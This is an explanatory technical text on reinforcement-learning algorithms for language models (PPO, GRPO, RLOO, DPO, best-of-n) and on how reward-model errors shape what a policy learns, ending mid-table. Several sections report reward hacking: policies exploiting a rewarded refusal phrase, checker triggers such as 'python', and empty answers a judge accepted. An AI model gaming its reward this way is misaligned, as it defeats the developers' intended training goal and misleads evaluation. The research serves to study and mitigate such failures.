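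Christiano and colleagues used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots. They preferred policy gradients because their reward model kept changing during training. A policy gradient agent scores each new batch with the latest reward model and then discards it, so only the critic retains anything from earlier rewards. GAIL, whose discriminator changes throughout training, was also a precedent. The researchers had to adjust only one setting, TRPO's entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping choices varied. Without enough of it, a policy that has settled on behaviour that earned high reward under the old model may never try behaviour that would earn more under the new one.

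Value-based methods are more exposed to a changing reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and usually acts by picking the action with the highest estimate. It trains each estimate towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The data come from a replay buffer, which stores past experience for the agent to reuse. This reduces the game time needed, but old rewards can persist in both the buffer and the Q-network, whose estimates add up rewards over many future steps.

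In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a changing reward model, using a version of DQN that learns from demonstrations and keeps the expert's experience in the replay buffer permanently. The agent beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games. The buffer stored each observation, the action, the discount factor and the next observation, but no reward. The current reward model computed the reward each time the agent sampled a stored transition, so every reward in an update came from the same version of the model.

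An agent that does store rewards can get the same result by relabelling the whole buffer after each change to the reward model. Either way, the buffer must contain everything the reward model takes as input, such as the four preceding observations in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. Even rescaling the rewards requires relabelling, since otherwise the agent would add up rewards measured on different scales.

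Relabelling corrects the targets, but the Q-network takes time to learn them. Ibarz and colleagues' agent passed reward information back one or three steps at a time, so a changed reward affected the estimates for much earlier states only after many updates. Their replay buffer also favoured transitions on which the network had recently made large errors, and it recalculated those errors only when it sampled a transition. A transition whose reward had just changed could therefore go unsampled for a while.

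DQN has to compare every possible action, which is impossible when an action is a set of continuous forces on a robot's joints. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a separate policy to find actions with high Q-values, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

The last term rewards varied behaviour, and α sets its weight. SAC keeps a policy, usually two Q-networks with slowly updated copies, and a replay buffer that needs the same relabelling as DQN's. SAC's main advantage is that it needs much less interaction with the environment, which helps most once the reward has stopped changing, as in Zhang and colleagues' transfer experiments.

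### One PPO step for a language model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps TRPO's ratio but replaces the constraint with a rule that needs only ordinary gradients. With a language model, one step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the system records the probability of every token it chose.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the last token receives the score. Every token also receives a KL term, −β log(π/π_ref), which is negative if the policy now favours the token more than the reference policy does.
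3. The critic predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing its predictions with the actual rewards gives an advantage for each token.
4. The trainer takes one or more gradient steps on the policy and the critic, then discards the batch.

Suppose a response has three tokens, the last of which marks the end of the text. The reward model gives it 1.0, and β is 0.1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
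|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reference policy's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| KL term | 0 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Reward model's score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reward still to come | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Advantage | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

In the table, the advantage is the reward still to come minus the critic's prediction. This is the λ = 1 case of generalised advantage estimation, the formula PPO normally uses, where λ can be set between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, each token's advantage depends only on its own reward and the change in the critic's prediction, so token 1 would get 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Lower values of λ make the updates less noisy but more affected by the critic's mistakes.

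The policy then maximises, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. With ε = 0.2, the objective improves as the probability of token 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and then goes flat. If the advantage were negative, it would go flat once the probability fell to 0.40. Clipping thus limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL term discourages it from drifting away from the reference policy over the whole run. On the first gradient step all the ratios are 1, so clipping has an effect only if the trainer reuses the batch or its data are slightly out of date.

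PPO uses a lot of memory because it can require four large models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. The policy and the critic are also being trained, which takes more memory than running them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, adds that the critic is hard to train well on language, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

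### How much of PPO is necessary

Researchers disagree about whether language models need PPO's safeguards. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem that barely arises in language models. An untrained robot controller acts almost at random, so its gradients are very noisy, whereas a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. When they varied λ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as λ decreased, which suggests that the bias introduced by the critic outweighed the benefit of reducing noise. PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing the clipping made no meaningful difference.

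In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also criticise clipping, but they reach the opposite conclusion about limiting the step. PPO clips an update that raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, because the ratio is 100, even though the policy has hardly changed. It does not clip an update that lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, even though nearly a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. Their alternative, DPPO, blocks updates based on how much probability has moved.

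One stability test used 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve, so a sound algorithm should have reached nearly 100% training accuracy. Without a trust region, training eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates. The main cause was the at most 0.5% of updates that cut the probability of a token in a poorly rated response by more than 0.5, for example from 0.9 to below 0.4. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

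The two results probably differ because the training setups differed. Ahmadian and colleagues trained on learned rewards with a policy that changed slowly between batches. The maths runs used separate software to generate responses and compute gradients, and the two programs assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This discrepancy grew during the unstable runs. A developer whose system has the same mismatch has good reason to keep some limit on the size of each policy update, but can decide separately whether to drop the critic.

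### Using other responses as the baseline

A language model can answer the same prompt many times, so the average score of its other answers can replace the critic. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples G responses and gives response i the advantage

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) applies the REINFORCE formula to the response as a whole. Leaving a response's own score out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on summarisation and dialogue, even plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and model, and RLOO also outperformed PPO throughout.

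Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) includes the response's own score in the average and divides by the standard deviation of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets this advantage, and the policy update uses PPO's clipped objective. GRPO also puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from each token's reward, so the advantages depend only on the reward model's scores. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question and took one gradient step per batch. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way against a learned reward raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

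DeepSeekMath argues that comparing each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt suits reward models, because they are trained on the same kind of comparison. That training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. RLOO and GRPO remove it by subtracting an average of the scores for the same prompt, whereas PPO's critic has to learn it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, which is convenient but can magnify tiny differences. If four responses score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, their GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, just as if the scores had been 0, 5, 5 and 10. A difference of 0.01 may well be noise in the reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) criticises GRPO for this because the calculation ignores how reliable each score is. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward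 Hacking* (2026) considers alongside the original, drops the division and uses only the score minus the group average. It also drops the division by response length, which in GRPO penalises each token of a long bad response less than each token of a short one.

### What one wrong score does to a group

Suppose a language model writes four responses to a prompt, and their correct scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward model scores the first three correctly but gives the fourth a score of 1.2, perhaps because that response sounds confident.

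| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| GRPO advantage | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −0.90 |
| RLOO advantage | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| **Reward model's score** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| RLOO advantage | −0.53 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.80 |

With the deserved scores, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.166, so C's GRPO advantage is 0.25/0.166, or 1.51. The error raises the mean to 0.60, which equals C's score, so C's advantage falls to zero even though C is the best response and the reward model scored it correctly. B's advantage changes from slightly positive to negative. RLOO produces the same pattern because each of its advantages is the score's difference from the group mean multiplied by G/(G−1), here 4/3.

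A larger error affects RLOO and GRPO differently. If the reward model gave D a score of 12, its RLOO advantage would be 11.6. Its GRPO advantage would be only 1.73, because no response in a group of four can score more than √3 standard deviations above the mean. But GRPO would now give the other three responses similar negative advantages (−0.62, −0.58 and −0.54), so the update would barely distinguish between them.

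If PPO's critic had learned to predict a reward of 0.35 for this prompt, C would at first keep its advantage of 0.25, and only D's advantage would be wrong. But if the reward model kept overrating responses like D, the critic would learn to predict 0.60, and C's advantage would fall to zero under PPO too.

A larger group averages out the reward model's random errors, but not a consistent preference for a certain kind of response. In a group of 64 responses, 16 of each kind, C's GRPO advantage falls only from 1.51 to 1.20 if the reward model overrates just one of the D responses. If it overrates all 16, the advantages are the same as in the group of four.

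### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also improve a system's answers without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This still optimises the learned reward. In the example above, best-of-4 would return D, which deserves 0.2, instead of C, which deserves 0.6.

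Best-of-n selection changes the distribution of answers, just as training does. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Best-of-n can therefore overoptimise too, but its KL divergence is limited to 5.9 nats even at n = 1,000.

Developers like best-of-n because it is simple and easy to reverse. It needs only the policy and the reward model in memory, with no gradients, and a developer who finds a fault in the reward model can replace it without retraining the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so errors that preserve the ranking do no harm. The disadvantage is that the policy must generate n responses for every answer, for as long as the system is in use.

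Some methods do the extra sampling during training instead. RAFT, for example, samples several responses, keeps the best one and fine-tunes the model on it. RLOO also learns from the responses that RAFT discards. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed RAFT on all their datasets and was less sensitive to noise in the rewards.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling. Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

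$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Every policy thus implies a reward. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves, for a winning response w and a losing response l,

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, which makes DPO much cheaper and easier to implement than PPO.

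Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's implies a score gap of only 0.14, or a 53% preference for the winner. To reach 90%, the policy must raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by a factor of over three billion. Such factors are possible because a response's probability is the product of many token probabilities. The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so training keeps pushing the ratio up for every labelled pair, including the mislabelled ones.

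DPO's loss also does not control which responses gain the probability that a rejected response loses. Zeng and colleagues describe a case with three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second response has zero probability, as long as the first has some. The policy could therefore give the first response 10% and the third 90%, although there is no evidence that the third is any good. An explicit KL penalty would rule this out, because the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never gives.

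Longer training can make the problem visible. In the summarisation experiments of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO got worse as training went on, so the researchers reported its results after 100,000 samples and PPO's after 300,000. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 judged responses from models trained on a standard set of dialogues. PPO won 42% of the match-ups, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

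The methods for language models have quite different requirements:

| Method | Models in training | Other models needed | New responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference policy, reward model | One or more |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | At least two |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | A group, often large |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | None |
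| Best-of-n | None | Policy, reward model | n for every answer |

### Recent comparisons

Few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test these algorithms on the same learned reward. One is in *IF-CRITIC* (2025), a paper about training a model to check whether responses follow instructions. The researchers trained the same language model with DPO and GRPO, using three sources of reward, and measured its average score on four general benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored about 56.85.

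| Source of reward | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model | 56.43 | 56.12 |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model used as a judge | 56.86 | 56.66 |
| IF-CRITIC | 56.98 | 57.59 |

With the conventional reward model, the algorithms' scores differed by only 0.31 points, and about half of that came from a single programming problem. Changing the source of the reward moved GRPO's score by almost 1.5 points. These benchmarks mainly measure whether training harmed the model's general abilities, so the algorithms could still differ more on instruction-following.

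Qi and colleagues compared GRPO with DPPO on two language models, both trained against an earlier Skywork reward model. DPPO raised the learned reward faster and to a higher level for both. That shows it is the better optimiser, but a higher learned reward isn't evidence of better responses. More useful evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by another language model, where one of the DPPO models won about 80% of its comparisons.

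A good optimiser may be a disadvantage when the reward is wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on models that answer questions about images and should refuse only the risky ones. The reward was a deliberately bad rule instead of a learned model. It gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge classed as reward hacking:

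| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53 across the three sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68 across the three sizes | | |
| DAPO | 67.2 | 48.5 | 45.5 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits. The researchers attribute GRPO's resistance to hacking to its division by the standard deviation, which fits the arithmetic above. If one response in a group of four finds the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO but only 1.73 under GRPO. However, GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward at the smallest size, so it may have hacked less because it had optimised less by the end of the run. A learned reward model rarely has a flaw this extreme, and RLOO and GRPO behave much more alike when the errors are smaller, as in the four-response example.

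*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest controlled study among these, with about 240 training runs, but it doesn't use a learned reward. It measured accuracy on school maths problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, while SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, came last of the main methods at 38.7%. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best of the methods tested at 85.8%, but the study has no GRPO result at that size. None of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed plain DPO. On harder maths problems, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5. A ranking from one small model on one task is therefore a poor guide to other models and tasks, and this probably applies to learned rewards as well.

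### What current training pipelines use

The main change since InstructGPT is that developers have moved away from using a separate critic. Qi and colleagues describe PPO as the standard algorithm for language models in 2026, but they count GRPO as a form of PPO because it uses the same clipped objective. They report that developers commonly use RLOO and GRPO to save the resources a critic requires. According to Lambert, DeepSeek has used GRPO to train several of its models.

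Projects that train models to reason agree less on which algorithm to use. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, which learned largely from automatic checks of its answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO, while Light-R1 and Xiaomi's MiMo used GRPO or a modified version. Logic-RL found PPO clearly better than GRPO, though other projects got good results with GRPO.

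Pipelines can also combine several of these methods. Zeng and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1's developers first used GRPO with automatic checks, which improved reasoning but left the model mixing languages in its answers. Later stages of fine-tuning and preference-based training addressed the language mixing. In such a pipeline, the learned reward covers qualities that a program can't easily check, such as readable writing. Errors in the reward are also hardest to detect for these qualities.

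## How a reward error changes what the policy learns

A wrong score affects the policy only through the updates it causes. If the policy never produces a certain response during training, the score the reward model would have given it has no effect. Random errors largely cancel out over many updates. The most damaging errors consistently favour something the policy can learn to do.

### Independent noise

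Suppose the proxy reward of a response is X + Z, where X is its true reward and Z is a random error unrelated to X. Selecting responses with high proxy rewards then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, much as the top scorers in an exam tend to be both able and lucky. If X and Z are normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a response with a proxy reward of c has an expected true reward of

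$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The bracket is the proxy gain, or how far the response's proxy reward is above average. The fraction is the share of that gain that is real. It is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X + Z, which is their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. The formula also holds approximately when Z isn't normal but always stays within narrow limits.

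If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward 1.6 points above average, and the other 0.4 is noise. Best-of-100 sampling would choose a response with an average proxy gain of 2.80 and a true gain of 2.24. Choosing by the true reward would gain 2.51, so the noise reduces the possible improvement by only about a tenth.

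The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward. Noise with a variance of 4 would reduce the fraction to 0.2, which makes optimisation inefficient but not harmful. The gap between the proxy gain and the true gain grows as optimisation continues, so its growth alone doesn't show that the true reward is falling.

In their experiments, however, Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall, so noise of this kind can't have been the only error. The formula can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not vanishingly rare. It can also fail if the error depends on the response. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of failure, in which the policy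 moves away from the reward model's training data, to explain most of the fall.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Automatic checkers, which mark an answer as right or wrong, make it easy to study random errors because researchers can flip some of the marks on purpose. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers 0.2. The gap between them is 0.5 instead of 1, but it still favours correct answers. In general the gap is

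$$J = 1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}.$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with such a checker in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, when J is above zero, the policy eventually learns as much as it would from perfect marks, but more slowly. When J is zero it learns nothing, and when J is below zero it gets worse. They found the same change at zero when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs.

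Real training runs are finite, though, and noisy marks can leave them with lower scores. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that the same project's runs at J = 0.3 reached scores of 14.6 to 16.0, against 20.8 with clean marks. Smaller amounts of noise often lower scores only slightly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on unit tests stayed between 0.87 and 0.91 for every tested combination of false positive and false negative rates up to 30%. The peak was still 0.78 when both rates were 50% and the marks carried no information about correctness, so most of the score in the less noisy runs didn't depend on accurate marks. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model reached 72% on a maths test with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise,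 while a Llama model's performance collapsed with 30% flipped.

Learned reward models tend to repeat their errors because they give similar wrong scores to similar responses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues imitated this with arithmetic tasks. The researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that had a particular feature, the trigger. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% in training without a trigger. It levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the product of the advantage the trigger gave and how often the policy used it at the start of training.

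Whether the policy finds such an error can depend on chance. In another study in the survey, a language model judged whether answers to maths problems were correct. Five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, with the policy mostly giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Why common responses have the most influence

The product of advantage and frequency comes directly from the policy gradient. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start with a single prompt and a finite list of possible responses. The policy stores a number for each response, called a logit, and gives response y a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit ℓ(y). Policy gradient training changes the logit at the rate

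$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),\qquad V=\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, with the policy's current average V as the baseline. The factor π(y) appears because a small increase in a response's logit shifts probability onto that response in proportion to the probability it already has.

The table applies the equation to the starting point of one of the paper's experiments, which has five possible responses, all scored correctly.

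| | Best response | Mediocre response | Each of three bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Rate of change of the logit | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The policy's average reward is 0, so the advantages equal the rewards. The mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces the mediocre response ten times as often. A response becomes more likely only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average growth rate of all the logits, which is 0.135 here. The best response's logit grows more slowly than that, so training at first makes the best response less likely.

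In a neural network, responses share parameters and their logits don't move independently. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each response a list of features φ(y), and the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt}=\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(r(z)-V\big)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The last factor measures how similar the features of z and y are. An update that makes one response more likely therefore also makes similar responses more likely, so a wrong score on particular responses can become a general tendency. If the reward model overrates a few confident answers, other confident answers become more likely too, including ones it would have scored correctly. The equation covers only one prompt, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the tendency can presumably spread between prompts.

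### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use these equations to classify errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward:

| Class | Reward error | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores higher than the best one | Maximising the proxy leads to the bad response, which is reward hacking |
| Harmful | A common bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best response | The policy can get stuck on the bad response |
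| Benign | A response has the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's starting average | The response loses probability anyway |
| Benign | A very improbable response has the wrong score | The error has almost no weight in the updates |
| Beneficial | A common mediocre response scores too low | The policy avoids getting stuck on it |

Errors in the first class are benign because the average proxy reward never falls during idealised training, so a response that starts below the average stays below it and always has a negative advantage. In the example, scoring a bad response −0.5 instead of −1 would make little difference. But scoring the best response below the average is harmful, because training then makes the best response less likely. A low-scoring response can also gain probability if its features resemble those of a high-scoring one.

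The paper proves that if the proxy wrongly scores only improbable responses, training on it and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy for a limited time. For example, suppose the largest error is 1 point, the feature lists have length 1, and the two policies may differ on at most 1% of their probability. The guarantee then holds up to time 1 in the equation if the wrongly scored responses start with a combined probability below about one in a million. For time 2, that starting probability must be below about one in 20 billion. An error on a rare response can therefore be harmless in a short run, yet in a long one the response can gain most of the policy's probability, particularly if it has the highest proxy reward.

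### How a mediocre response can trap the policy

Continuing the five-response example with the equation shows why an underestimate can help. When the mediocre response reaches a probability of 98%, the best one has fallen from 5% to about 0.6%, and its logit is growing at about 0.001 instead of 0.05. The best response still has the higher reward, so the policy will eventually switch to it, but progress has almost stopped.

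If the reward model instead mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy's average proxy reward becomes −0.9. The best response then has an advantage of 1.9 and every other response has one of −0.1, so the best response gains probability from the start. The policy reaches the best response sooner with this large error than with the error-free reward.

The paper's main theorem compares these two cases in terms of p, the starting probability of the best response. With correct scores, the time needed to come close to the highest true reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13). If the mediocre response scores as low as the bad ones, the time is at most proportional to 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but only as p^(−1/13), so the best response would have to become ten trillion times rarer to increase the ratio tenfold. These are bounds,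 and the actual difference may be larger.

The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions: a single prompt, unrelated responses, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty. It also restricts the starting policy. For the rewards in the example, the best response must start with a probability below roughly one in a million, and the bad responses must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%.

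In the controlled experiments, the mediocre response always started at 50% probability and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. With correct scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled, and it stalled for longer when the best response was rarer. When the mediocre response scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The same pattern appeared when the policy learned from sampled responses instead of exact gradients. These conditions were less restrictive than the theorem's, so the trap is not limited to the cases the theorem covers, although the policies were tiny compared with a language model.

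Similarity between a mediocre response and the best one can worsen or remove the risk that the policy gets stuck on the mediocre one. If their features point in opposite directions, each update that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, and the policy may never reach the best response. If their features are similar, making the mediocre response more likely can also make the best one more likely. A proof with one missing step probably has a lot in common with a complete proof, whereas a lucky guess at the answer may not. A reward model that underrates the incomplete proof could therefore slow learning.

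A reward error that helps policy gradient training can do harm in best-of-4 sampling. With correct scores, sampling from the example's starting policy gives an average true reward of 0.76. The best response is missing from 81% of groups of four, and in those groups the mediocre response is usually the best one available. If the reward model scores the mediocre response the same as the bad ones, the average falls to 0.14.

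### A test with partial credit

Shang and colleagues also looked for the trap in a language model, using a reward that gives partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, so it overrated responses that met only one.

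When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the other half. The failures occurred because this reward works only if the policy produces fully correct responses often enough to learn from them. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. The researchers found similar patterns with a Llama and an OLMo model.

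The starting probabilities didn't explain everything. With partial credit, the policy quickly learned both constraints in some pairs whose starting probabilities were very different. The paper also cites an earlier result on tasks where the policy almost never gives a fully correct answer at first. On those tasks, starting with partial credit and later switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

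### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it orders correctly. This treats every wrong ordering as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores a wrong ordering if the worse response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the policy's answers score 2.0 on average, and the reward model gives 1.0 to the better response in a comparison and 1.5 to the worse one. Harm-aware accuracy ignores this mistake because training would discourage both responses. The measure can miss harmful errors, though, because the better response may be excellent, and the comparison shows only that it is better than the other one.

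Calculating the new metric requires sampling from the policy, and the same reward model can get different results for different policies. The researchers estimated each average from ten responses, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

To test the metric, they trained four language models with RLOO against each of 13 public reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. The table shows how well each type of accuracy predicted the increase in true reward after training, measured by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are reversed. The last two columns show how much of the best achievable increase a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. The values follow from the paper's published results.

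| Language model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

For both Llama models, harm-aware accuracy identified the reward model that worked best. For OLMo, both correlations were negative, and harm-aware accuracy led to a slightly worse choice. For Qwen, the two metrics were almost identical because very few of the wrongly ordered comparisons met the condition for being ignored. This is probably because Qwen had no fine-tuning, so its own answers scored lower than almost everything in the comparison data.

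With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and none of these correlations is that large. Six of the 13 models come from the same Skywork series. The results are stronger evidence that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide than that harm-aware accuracy is a good one.

The researchers also gave more weight to comparisons between responses the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. Both types of accuracy were much weaker predictors when the comparisons came from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark, instead of the training prompts.

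A single accuracy figure can miss large differences in how a reward model affects different policies. One reward model in the test, a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM model, ordered 82.8% of the comparisons correctly, close to the middle of the group. It improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but it lowered the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama model to the original in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy was 85.0% for this pairing, so it did not reveal the problem either. Both metrics are computed only on responses already in the dataset, so they can miss errors on responses that the policy discovers during training.

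### When the scores barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training. Suppose it gives scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to the responses a policy usually writes, and 1.0 to an excellent response the policy almost never writes. Nearly all the advantages the policy encounters will then be about 0.01 or less.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove in their first theorem that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy, and for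 any standard policy that generates text token by token.

Low reward variance makes the objective flat. All of the policy's likely responses earn nearly the same reward, so a small change in the policy barely changes the average reward. To rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly, the proof also shows that the objective's higher derivatives are small.

A second theorem compares two reward models, using a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one very good response far above the others, but may rank those others almost entirely wrongly. These errors do little harm because the good response has by far the largest advantage.

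In the main experiment, the researchers trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own responses; the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also took the true reward, again supplied by ArmoRM, and compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

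| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
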